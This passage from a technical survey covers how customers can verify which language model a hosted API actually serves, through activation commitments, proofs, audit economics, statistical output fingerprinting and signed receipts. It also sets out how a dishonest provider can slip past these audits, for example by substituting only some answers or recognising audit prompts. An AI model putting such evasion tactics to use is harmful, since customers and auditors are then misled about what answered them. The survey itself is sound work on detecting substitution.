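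Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's single fixed threshold too loose to catch quantisation. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides derive from a shared seed, and records the short result:

f = P·a

The verifier computes its own version from the rerun and measures the distance between the two. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so a few numbers can replace 4,096. Two tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly while wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of honest batches. The records were 25 to 75 percent smaller than TOPLOC's at the same accuracy.

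### Who decides what counts as noise

A verifier sets the tolerance by running the claimed model on every set-up it considers honest and recording how much the results vary. Admitting more set-ups widens the tolerance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to one widely used inference library changed the results about as much as compressing the model's KV cache (its stored values for earlier tokens) to 8 bits. They left that library out of the main comparison because admitting it would have made the compression undetectable. Even without that library, once they pooled two types of GPU, their standard score could no longer detect the smallest changes they had planted, such as a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier could detect these changes again when it copied the provider's hardware and software exactly.

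A provider can therefore gain room to cheat by insisting that it serves the model on many kinds of machine. The verifier should ask it to record the GPU type, software version and number of GPUs with each answer, before the challenge, and should rerun the request on a matching set-up. The verifier can then use a narrow tolerance for each configuration instead of one wide tolerance for all of them.

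Ong and colleagues warn that customers could also exploit the noise by searching for prompts that make the arithmetic unusually unstable, so that an honest provider fails its audit. This becomes a practical concern once a failed audit costs the provider money.

Deterministic inference removes the need for a tolerance. Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed in 2025 that GPU programs can add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, software and type of GPU stay the same, two runs then match bit for bit, and the verifier can test for equality. Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5 percent in its own production training runs, and DeepSeek calls its overhead minimal. The overhead might be higher for a busy commercial service, since fixing the order of operations rules out some optimizations that speed up serving. Providers with several generations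 of GPU would still need a matching verifier for each.

### Did the model write the text or only read it?

Matching activations show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write with a cheaper model and use the claimed model only to compute the record, and every number in that record would be genuine. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

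Researchers disagree about how much such a provider would save. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves nothing, because it still has to run the full model over the text. But it can do so in a single prefill pass, and they estimate that prefill has three to five times the throughput of generating text. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, the provider would pay roughly 30 to 43 percent of what it costs to generate the reply with the expensive model. Liu measured 97 percent of that cost, but used a model with 1.7 billion weights on a single serving system, and cautions that parallel hardware could change the figure. Until someone repeats the measurement on a large commercial service, it is safer to assume that the saving is real.

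Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs add random noise, scaled by the temperature T, to each candidate's score and pick the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i and g_i is noise generated from a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can compute the noise, so the choice of token is almost fully determined. Suppose T is 1, the verifier's logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2.01 and 1.49, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.11 and 2.39, so the reply should contain "dog". If it contains "cat", the verifier records a gap of 0.28. An honest provider's rounding differences change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, and the gap is then close to zero.

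More than 98 percent of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier. Text from another model would rarely match the tokens produced with the seed at that rate. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, but usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit compression of the KV cache, because a lightly altered model produces the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time.

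Token-DiFR needs no separate commitment or stored activations, because the reply is the evidence and the provider can't change it after sending it. The verifier must control the seed, which many services don't allow. Greedy requests use no noise, so anyone with the weights can already check them, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. For other requests, a verifier without control of the seed can use cross-entropy, the average improbability of the reply under the claimed model. Detecting quantisation this way takes five to ten times as many samples, and a provider can adjust its settings until the average looks right.

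### Traces of sparse-autoencoder features

Liu's scheme, from April 2026, commits to a more interpretable record. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train these networks to study how models work, and many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each token position t, the provider keeps the 32 strongest features with their values and hashes them into a leaf:

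leaf_t = H("LEAF" ‖ meta ‖ t ‖ features_t)

The "meta" field identifies the model, the request and the answer. The provider publishes the tree's root with the answer, and the verifier opens random positions.

To score an opened position, the verifier uses a public library of 96 probes, prompts whose typical features Liu measured on the genuine model. For probe i and feature j, the library lists a mean value μ_ij and a noise level σ_ij. The score for one probe is the average, over its 32 features, of

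|f_tj − μ_ij| / σ_ij

where f_tj is the value the provider committed to, or zero if that feature is missing from the record. The verifier averages over the probes and rejects the session if the result exceeds a threshold. For Qwen3-1.7B the threshold is 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest runs. With no honest run above it, the true rate of false rejection could still be as high as 2.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

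The scheme rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tested against three models, the largest with 9 billion weights. Some were other models, and others were smaller models that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine features with full knowledge of the probes. The closest scored 4.19, which is 2.78 times the threshold, and its perplexity had risen by 55 percent, making it a noticeably worse language model. On the 9-billion-weight Gemma model, the best imitation scored 40 times the threshold and wrote unusable text.

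These margins are encouraging, but the training run behind the closest imitation took 24 minutes on one modest GPU and cost about 32 cents. A provider that stood to save a lot on computing could spend many thousands of times as much. Liu makes no claim about full retraining, stronger attacks that target the scoring rule directly, or models with 70 billion weights, which providers have the most reason to replace. The scheme also works only if someone has trained a good sparse autoencoder for the model.

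Liu also argues that nobody can invent a passing record without running the model. The library uses 1,472 different features and a record holds only 32 per position, so a forged record must miss nearly all of them and, by Liu's calculation, score at least 37. But an honest record also holds 32 features per position and must also miss nearly all of them, yet honest runs scored no more than 1.51. The honest scores presumably come from comparing each probe only with a run of its own prompt. If so, the bound does not apply to a forger whose record is checked the same way, and the evidence concerns a public list of prompts more than ordinary traffic.

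The scheme adds little overhead when requests are batched. Recording the features slowed the model by at most 2.1 percent in batches of 32, compared with 18.5 percent when it handled one request at a time. Each request needs only 224 bytes of evidence.

### Checks that avoid a full rerun

TOPLOC and DiFR require a verifier with enough GPU memory to run the whole model. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this by checking a thin path through the network. Each activation depends on the ones that feed into it:

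a_j = φ(Σ w_ij·a_i)

where the w_ij are weights and φ is a fixed function. If two activations of 4 and 1 feed into a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1, and the neuron's committed activation must equal φ(1). The verifier can confirm this with a few multiplications, as long as it can look up the genuine weights.

Checking a single random neuron often misses a wrong answer, because in experiments the traces of two models typically diverged only in the later layers. The protocol starts at a random output neuron, checks it, then checks a randomly chosen input to that neuron, and continues back to the prompt, which the provider cannot change. To pass, a forger would need a false trace in which many of these paths from the wrong answer back to the real prompt are consistent with the real weights. Anchuri and colleagues never saw a very different model pass, and several direct attempts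 to forge a trace for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B also failed.

The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for older zero-knowledge systems. But the formal guarantee covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the claimed model's, so it may not cover a 4-bit copy that gives nearly the same answers. The openings also reveal activations and weights, which matters little for an open model but would worry the owner of a closed one.

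The same paper describes a variant for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, they compare their records at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of the half where they diverge, and so on until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. The verifier performs that step itself. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Both servers must round numbers identically, because otherwise two honest servers could disagree.

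*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashes in the tree with commitments to polynomials, so an opening needs one short proof per level instead of a list of neighbouring hashes. It arranges the polynomials along the model's natural dimensions, such as layers and tokens, in a structure called a Terkle tree. For Llama 2, this added 0.97 percent of inference time for the provider and 0.12 percent for the verifier, which did not need a GPU.

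In their comparison, Terkle trees verify more than a thousand times as fast as Merkle trees. But the Merkle trees in that test had 64 branches per node, so each opening at the largest size needed 252 neighbouring hashes. A binary Merkle tree of the same size needs 24, so the advantage over a well-chosen Merkle tree is probably much smaller.

The verifier in TensorCommitments concentrates its challenges on the layers that most affect the output, which improved detection of targeted changes by up to 48 percent over the best earlier method. Baser and colleagues note that opening a commitment to a false value is practically impossible, but the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which positions the verifier picks. A valid opening also doesn't show where the committed numbers came from.

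CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is designed to work with existing services without changing their GPU programs. A routine audit of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. The provider has to keep the trace for every answer, because it cannot know which ones someone will audit, and this slows it by 12 to 14 percent. FlashProve, used on one request in a thousand, would add only 7 to 9 percent and give much stronger evidence about each audited answer. CommitLLM adds less overhead than FlashProve when auditors want to check a larger share of the traffic.

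| Protocol | The verifier's work | Reported burden on the provider | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | One pass of the full model | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Models up to 70 billion weights |
| Activation-DiFR | One pass of the full model | A few bytes per token | Models up to 30 billion weights |
| Token-DiFR | One pass of the full model with the same seed | None | Models up to 30 billion weights |
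| Sparse-autoencoder traces | Comparison with a library of reference features | At most 2.1% more time in batches of 32 | Models up to 9 billion weights |
| Sampled paths | One neuron per layer on each path | Milliseconds per request | ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B |
| TensorCommitments | Short proofs for selected layers | 0.97% more time | Llama 2 and others |
| CommitLLM | 1.3 ms per token on a processor | 12–14% more time | Models up to 70 billion weights |

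### How many requests to audit

Suppose a provider substitutes the model on a share s of requests, the verifier audits a share a at random, and an audit detects a substituted answer with probability d. Each request then exposes the provider with probability s·a·d, and the chance of escaping over n requests is

(1 − s·a·d)^n

Suppose 10 percent of 5,000 answers are substituted (s = 0.10, n = 5,000), the verifier audits a random 1 percent (a = 0.01), and an audit catches a substituted answer with probability 0.95 (d). The chance that every substitution escapes detection is then 0.9 percent, even though the verifier audits only about 50 answers, about five of them substituted.

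The result depends heavily on how much traffic the verifier sees. If the verifier were one customer with 100 requests, the same provider would have a 91 percent chance of escaping detection, so customers do better to pool their audits. A provider that substitutes only 1 percent of requests has a 62 percent chance of escaping detection over 5,000 requests. But however thinly a provider spreads its substitutions, the first detection comes, on average, after 1/(a·d), or about 105, substituted requests.

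The formula assumes that the provider cannot predict which requests the verifier will choose, and that the audits are independent. Opening more positions in one answer helps much less than auditing more answers. In Liu's tests, scores from the same session had a correlation of 0.88. By the standard formula for correlated samples, ten such positions carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

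False rejections accumulate in the same way. If an honest provider fails 1 percent of audits, it has a 39 percent chance of failing at least one of 50. Cutting the failure rate to 0.01 percent lowers that chance to 0.5 percent, but the verifier must then widen its tolerance or collect more evidence per audit. A sensible compromise is to follow a first failure with a closer check, using more tokens and matching hardware, before accusing the provider.

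### Making substitution unprofitable

An audit that rarely happens can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let Δ be the saving on a substituted request and F the penalty for a detected one. Substitution loses money on average if

a·d·F > Δ

With a = 1 percent and d = 0.95, the penalty must exceed 105 times the saving. If the cheap model saves a tenth of a cent per request, a fine of 11 cents is enough. If it saves half the price of a request and the only penalty is a refund of that price, the verifier would have to detect more than half of all substitutions.

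Small fines also limit the harm from false rejections. An honest provider that fails 1 percent of audits would pay an average of about 1 percent of Δ per request. A contract that ends at the first failure would harm the same provider far more.

Some blockchain services deduct fines from a provider's advance deposit, or stake. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that the usual calculation fails when each fine is a fraction of the remaining stake. With a stake of 1,000 dollars and a fine of 20 percent, the first detection costs the provider 200 dollars, the second 160 and the third 128. The saving from cheating stays the same, so a provider that starts with a barely sufficient stake soon profits from substitution.

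Their corrected condition, for audits that never err, is

a·α·S ≥ Δ·(1 + δ·a·α / (1 − δ))

S is the initial stake, α the fraction taken per detection, and δ the probability that the provider stays with the service for another round. With a = 1 percent, α = 20 percent and δ = 0.95, the stake must be 3.8 percent larger than the simple condition requires. Shang and colleagues take a round to be a day and place δ between 0.92 and 0.98. But the daily exit rates they cite, 0.5 to 1.5 percent, imply that δ is between about 0.985 and 0.995, where the extra stake is 13 to 39 percent, so the problem is larger than their main figures suggest. Using their own range for δ, they estimate that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5 to 8 percent at three existing services, all of which meet the simple condition.

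They propose to audit more often after a failure, fine repeat offenders more heavily and release deposits slowly. In simulation, these measures cut the gain from cheating by 31 to 54 percent. A service could also take the whole stake at the first detection, which closes the gap but severely punishes an honest provider that is falsely rejected. Alternatively, it could require the provider to restore its stake after each fine, so that the penalty never shrinks.

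Many users cannot seize a provider's stake or obtain the weights needed for an audit. In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) study what competition alone can achieve. In their mechanism, the user tries several providers, then gives most of the work to the best one for as long as it delivers at least the value that the runner-up offered in the trial. Afterwards, every provider receives some unmonitored requests as a reward for having behaved well in the trial. They prove that this guarantees the user close to the second-best provider's value over a long run of requests, and that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee substantially more. The proof assumes that providers do not collude and know how well their own models perform. Under these rules, the best provider profits most by lowering its quality to the runner-up's level, if necessary by substituting another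 model. The user therefore gets reasonable value for money but no assurance about which model answered.

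## Statistical tests on a model's outputs

Most of the checks so far need something from the provider, such as a commitment, a hardware report or a proof. A user whose provider offers none of these can still test the model by asking it questions and studying the answers. Every model produces certain words, numbers and phrasings more often than others. These tendencies form a behavioural fingerprint, a statistical pattern that a verifier can compare with the genuine model's.

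One answer is weak evidence because models usually pick words at random and two models may give the same reply. The verifier therefore collects many answers and tests the null hypothesis that they follow the genuine model's distribution. The test's significance level is the rate of false rejections that the verifier tolerates, often 5 percent. The test's power is the probability that it detects a substitution, so its soundness error is one minus the power.

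### Comparing two samples of answers

The audit of 31 Llama endpoints by Gao and colleagues used a two-sample test. The verifier sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a genuine copy, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the genuine model P, z and z′ are answers from the endpoint Q, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions where both answers have the same token.

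Suppose the genuine model completes "The cat sat on the" with "warm mat" half the time and "warm rug" the other half, while the endpoint always returns "warm mat". Two genuine answers always have the same first word and have the same second word half the time, so they match in 1.5 positions on average. Two endpoint answers match in 2, and a genuine answer and an endpoint answer match in 1.5 on average. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 1.5 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the endpoint served the genuine model, all three averages would be 1.5 and the MMD would be zero.

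Small samples can differ by chance. To measure how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, the verifier pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the MMD and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. With four answers from each side, in the proportions above, the p-value is 43 percent, so the difference is almost no evidence that the models differ. With ten from each side it is 3.3 percent, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis of identical output distributions at the 5 percent level.

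Gao and colleagues simulated audits of 250 queries, with 25 prompts each answered ten times on average. The prompts asked the model to continue fragments of Wikipedia in five languages. At a 5 percent significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the test has to compare their answers character by character, which makes it less sensitive. Among 13 models, it still detected every swap in every simulation, except swaps within the Llama family. Its power to tell Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B was 75 percent. Models from the same family also wrote more similar text than models of the same size. This helps a dishonest provider, because a smaller model from the same family is both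 the obvious replacement and the hardest to detect.

A user of a closed model can use saved answers as the reference instead of weights, comparing answers collected from the API today with answers from the same API next month. This reveals a change, but not whether the earlier model was the right one.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A test that sends each prompt ten times produces an unusual pattern of traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API only once. The verifier instead uses a genuine local copy of the model to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

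The local copy then scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the answer's token. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, an answer whose three tokens ranked first, first and fourth scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46. The API only has to return text, because the local copy supplies the rankings.

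For each prompt, the verifier records r, the fraction of local answers that score below the API's answer, and breaks ties at random. If the API runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the n values are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. Four values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the API keeps choosing words that the genuine model considers unlikely.

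Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over every share of answers that could come from a substituted model, from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average power was 39, 59 and 64 percent. For 8-bit copies it was 5, 5 and 13 percent. Since the test rejects honest endpoints 5 percent of the time, it is close to useless against 8-bit copies. The MMD test, with the same number of API queries, had an average power between 21 and 63 percent on the 4-bit copies. Hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safeguards were easier to detect, and the rank test's average power against them was at least 86 percent.

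The two tests also differ in what triggers a false rejection. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected it every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent. The rank test rejected the endpoint only 19 percent of the time, even with the space missing.

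### Identifying a model from a list of candidates

Both tests above compare an endpoint with one claimed model. An identity classifier picks the most likely model from a list, so it can also identify a substitute. The simplest method is to ask the model for its name, but *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) shows that this fails. OpenChat 3.5 called itself ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Models can give the wrong name because many learn from text that other models wrote, and a system prompt can also override the name.

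LLMmap sends a model eight questions and passes the replies to a trained classifier. The questions are chosen to draw different replies from different models, but similar replies from one model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Questions about a model's training data work well even when the reply is false, because each model tends to invent its own answer. The classifier recognised 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but someone must first collect labelled replies from every model it is meant to recognise.

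Text classifiers have trouble detecting quantisation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained four classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training examples per version. Every accuracy fell between 48 and 52 percent, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98 percent when telling different models apart and about 80 percent when telling apart sizes in one series.

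*KBF* (2026) tests a model's identity by its factual recall near the boundary of its knowledge. It compares a reseller's endpoint with the developer's official API, so it also works for closed models. The test detected all 155 substitutions across 16 endpoints and rejected none of the 16 genuine controls. Sixteen controls are too few to establish a low false-rejection rate, since a test that wrongly rejects 17 percent of genuine endpoints would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty.

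### One-word answers

Models give biased answers when asked to choose at random, and Bruckner uses these biases to identify them. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. The full test has ten such tasks, including naming a random animal, naming a favourite colour and flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 combinations. Each query needs only a one-word answer.

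For each combination, the verifier compares the endpoint's answers with the reference answers by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P ‖ M) + ½·KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two answer distributions P and Q is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over answers drawn from P. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 or 37 equally often, it is 0.31. The verifier averages the divergence over all the combinations and rejects the endpoint if the average exceeds a threshold.

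Bruckner tested 165 models and reported the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false rejections and missed substitutions are equally common.

| Combinations used | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 queries costs from hundredths of a cent to a few cents. The reference is a deployment that the verifier trusts, usually the developer's own API. The test separates genuine models from impostors less well when the reference and the endpoint come from different hosts.

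The method is weaker at naming a model's family, which it did correctly for 59.5 percent of models, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. Heavy retraining can erase the signal, as with an NVIDIA model built on Llama 3.3 whose answers most resembled Qwen's. Bruckner expects quantisation to alter the answers but gives no separate error rate for it. The test also excludes models that always reason before they answer, which is a serious gap because many leading models now do so.

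### Recognising the model inside a coding agent

Many developers now use a model through a coding agent, where a program called a harness lets the model read and edit files and run commands. The harness adds its own instructions and feedback, which disturb the fingerprints that other tests look for. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the model from how it goes about its tasks.

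LIDAR gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in a normal and an altered version. The jobs show, respectively, whether the agent tests its own repair, how it reacts when a test fails for a temporary reason, and whether it follows the user's instructions when an outdated test contradicts them. The six runs yield 272 measurements, such as whether the last test came before or after the last edit. LIDAR compares these with 15 earlier sets of runs for each candidate model, recorded with the same harness.

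LIDAR identified the correct model among 24 candidates from eight families 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the harness. In the same harnesses, LLMmap was correct 45 to 57 percent of the time, and an adapted MMD test 67 to 81 percent. The candidates included close relatives such as GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but no quantised copies.

LIDAR was less accurate when the model might not be on the list. In that case, it accepted and correctly named 71 to 76 percent of the listed models, and wrongly accepted 12 to 15 percent of the unlisted ones. Wang and colleagues have not tested LIDAR against a provider that switches models partway through a job or trains one model to imitate another's behavior.

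| Test | Reference needed | Queries per audit | Separates families and sizes? | Separates quantisation levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from a genuine copy | 250 | Families yes; sizes less reliably | Often, but weak between 16 and 32 bits |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Genuine weights | 100 | Yes | 4-bit partly, 8-bit rarely |
| LLMmap (Pasquini and colleagues) | Labelled replies from each candidate | 8 | Yes, among listed models | Not shown |
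| One-word answers (Bruckner) | A trusted endpoint | 120 to 600 | Yes, with errors of 7 to 11% | Not measured |
| LIDAR (Wang and colleagues) | 90 recorded runs per model and harness | 6 programming jobs | Yes, among listed models | Not tested |

### What happens when the provider resists

Cai and colleagues tested the main output checks against providers that try to avoid detection. One simple tactic is to substitute only some of the answers. To test it, they mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of a genuine Llama model and applied the MMD test. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the copy. For larger models, the test worked when every answer came from the copy, but its power fell to about 5 percent when only a fifth did. The test also rejects honest endpoints at that rate, so it could not distinguish them from endpoints that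 substituted a fifth of their answers.

The formula explains the steep fall. If a share s of the answers comes from a substitute Q, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − s)P + sQ, and

MMD(P, (1 − s)P + sQ) = s²·MMD(P, Q)

Only 4 percent of the signal remains at a share of 20 percent, and 1 percent remains at a share of 10 percent, where the verifier needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

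Another tactic exploits fixed test questions. Benchmark questions are published, so the filtering providers that Bruckner describes can recognise them. The same weakness affects questions about a model's identity and any published list of fingerprinting prompts. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using everyday prompts, and Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for each audit.

Benchmarks would miss many substitutions even without this tactic. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. On the hardest subset of GPQA, the copy did better than the original. A provider can also blame a low score on temperature, the setting that controls randomness, if it doesn't disclose the value it uses.

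Cai and colleagues found the strongest software signal in log probabilities, which some APIs return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. Suppose the genuine model gives a word a probability of 0.62 and the quantised copy gives it 0.59. A verifier who sees only text needs about a thousand answers to distinguish the two, because each answer shows only whether the word appeared. If the API returns log probabilities, the verifier can see the difference in one answer.

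Log probabilities are still noisy because, like activations, they vary with hardware and software. The verifier also needs the genuine weights. Most importantly, the provider decides whether to return log probabilities at all. Of 11 companies that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned none, and two returned only the chosen token's log probability. A dishonest provider could also return genuine log probabilities only for requests that look like audits.

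They concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and recommended trusted execution environments. Hardware attestation identifies the loaded model directly, so a provider gains nothing on the attested machine by recognising test questions or mixing in a few answers from a cheaper model. In their test on one H100, attestation reduced throughput by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. However, they made this recommendation before the TEE.fail attack, which weakened the case for it.

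### Looking for the odd answers out

Later work has made partial substitution easier to detect. Averaging over a whole batch dilutes a few substituted answers, so *API-TAIL* examines each answer separately. The verifier runs the genuine weights over an answer and adds up how surprising each token is. The model's own probabilities also determine how surprising a typical answer would be and how much that varies. The score z is the number of standard deviations between the two:

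z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected total under the model is 80, with a standard deviation of 12, an answer that totals 125 scores 3.75. The verifier first chooses the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks most typical, which cancels most harmless differences in settings. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and rejects the endpoint if there are too many. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

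With 200 queries, the test had at least 69 percent power to detect 10 percent substitution in 13 of 16 trials. Its false rejection rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. In the main comparison, which used short answers, the MMD and rank tests had no power when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

The test can still miss substitutes closely related to the claimed model. One deployment of Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's previous release, was almost undetectable in long answers, even with 400 queries. Several 4-bit endpoints passed on short answers, and the test counts some quantised versions as legitimate anyway, so a customer who cares about numerical precision needs a different check.

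When a verifier suspects partial substitution, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* provides a method for estimating the share of traffic that went to another model. The method starts with a small pilot to predict how many queries the audit will need, then reuses the pilot's answers in the audit.

A provider may also modify the substitute model instead of changing how requests are routed. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a small model could be made to pass consistently as a larger one on representative output tests. A mismatch is therefore stronger evidence that the model was substituted than a match is that it was not.

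### False alarms across a thousand endpoints

A test with a 1 percent false rejection rate flags about ten of every 1,000 honest endpoints. How likely a flagged endpoint is to be dishonest depends on how common substitution is, which nobody knows.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 endpoints substitute the model and the test has a power of 80 percent. It would catch 8 of them and also flag about 10 of the 990 honest endpoints, so more than half of its flags would be false. With error rates of 7.3 percent, like those of Bruckner's full test, it would catch 9 and flag 72 honest endpoints, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Repeated testing adds more false flags, as it does in activation audits.

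A second test with fresh questions helps if the first failure was due to chance. In the example with 1 percent false rejections, requiring two failures flags about 6 of the dishonest endpoints and an average of 0.1 honest ones. These figures assume that the two results are independent, but the Mistral endpoint with the missing space would fail the MMD test every time. After a failure, a verifier should therefore seek a different kind of evidence, such as the provider's settings or a proof for some of the disputed answers, before making a public accusation.

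### Why these tests belong beside cryptography

Output tests are the only checks in this group that a customer can start without the provider's permission. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls ordinary output tests brittle and proposes hiding a statistical mark, which an auditor can check with a secret key, in the reasoning summaries that some services show with their answers. But the provider must agree to generate its summaries with the auditor's tools, and a valid mark doesn't show that the model that wrote the summary also wrote the answer.

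Ordinary output tests also fail for different reasons from the other checks. They use no attestation key, so a provider cannot pass them by stealing one from a processor, and a bug in a proof verifier does not affect them. They can also expose an altered system prompt that a check on the weights would miss. For example, when an endpoint added its own system prompt, *API-TAIL* rejected it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent of those with long ones.

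Unlike a proof, an output test can reveal that the committed weights are not the advertised ones. It compares the model's answers with a reference that the provider doesn't control, so it can detect the wrong model if that model behaves differently.

Bruckner found that one-word answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of Qwen3-235B, an open model, as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not proof of deception. The resemblance appeared only because Bruckner compared every model with all the others. A commitment to Palmyra X5's weights or a comparison with Writer's own API would not have revealed it.

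## Linking the checks so that they concern the same answer

A customer could hold a valid signature on a model file, a genuine hardware report and a correct zero-knowledge proof, and still have an answer from the wrong model. Suppose a provider keeps the signed file of a 70-billion-weight model on machine A, which produces the hardware report. The provider also generates the proof for an answer that machine A gave to an auditor, but sends the customer's request to machine B, which runs a model with 7 billion weights. The signature covers the file, the report covers machine A and the proof covers the auditor's request, so all three are valid but none covers the customer's answer.

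A binding ensures that two checks concern the same model, request and answer, usually by putting the values that both checks rely on into a single signed or proved statement.

### Three substitutions behind valid credentials

Coslett (2026), in *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, argues that the many identity checks companies already run on their AI services authenticate files, credentials and agents but don't establish which neural network is computing. In a companion note, *Measured Model Substitution Under Valid Agent Credentials*, Coslett tested this with real requests to a live endpoint, changing the model in three scenarios. Every conventional control that applied to each scenario stayed valid. Across the three, these controls were the signed token that identifies a running workload, the health checks, the continuity of the gateway process, the file manifest and the API key. Only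 a measurement of the geometry of the model's activations during ordinary text processing revealed the change, and a policy program then refused the request.

None of the controls had malfunctioned. An API key identifies a customer, a health check confirms that a program responds, and a manifest describes files on a disk. All three can stay the same while the weights in the GPU's memory change.

The experiment demonstrates the gap but is little evidence of how good the detector is. The detector caught all three substitutions, but one that misses half of all substitutions would do the same one time in eight. Coslett has patents pending in this area and so has an interest in the result. The measurement took 5.7 to 6.7 seconds on one A100 GPU with the model already loaded, which is too slow to run on every request. Running it every ten minutes would take about 1 percent of the GPU's time, but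 someone could swap the model and swap it back between measurements.

### A receipt for one answer

To tie the checks to a particular answer, the provider can return a signed receipt with it. Suppose a customer sends a 20-page lease and asks whether it allows subletting. The approved software runs in a trusted execution environment, where it creates a signing key and puts a hash of the public half, K, in the attestation report. It then returns the answer together with

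receipt = Sign_K(R, c, p, a, n, t, T)

where Sign_K is a signature that anyone can check with K.

| Field | Content | False claim that passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Root of the weights | The large model answered, when the machine also holds a small one and used that |
| c | Hash of the configuration | The model followed its published instructions, when it had a different system prompt |
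| p | Hash of the prompt | The model read the whole lease, when it read only the first page |
| a | Hash of the answer | The model wrote "no", when someone changed its "yes" after inference |
| n | The customer's nonce | The model has just answered, when the provider is replaying last month's reply to the same question |
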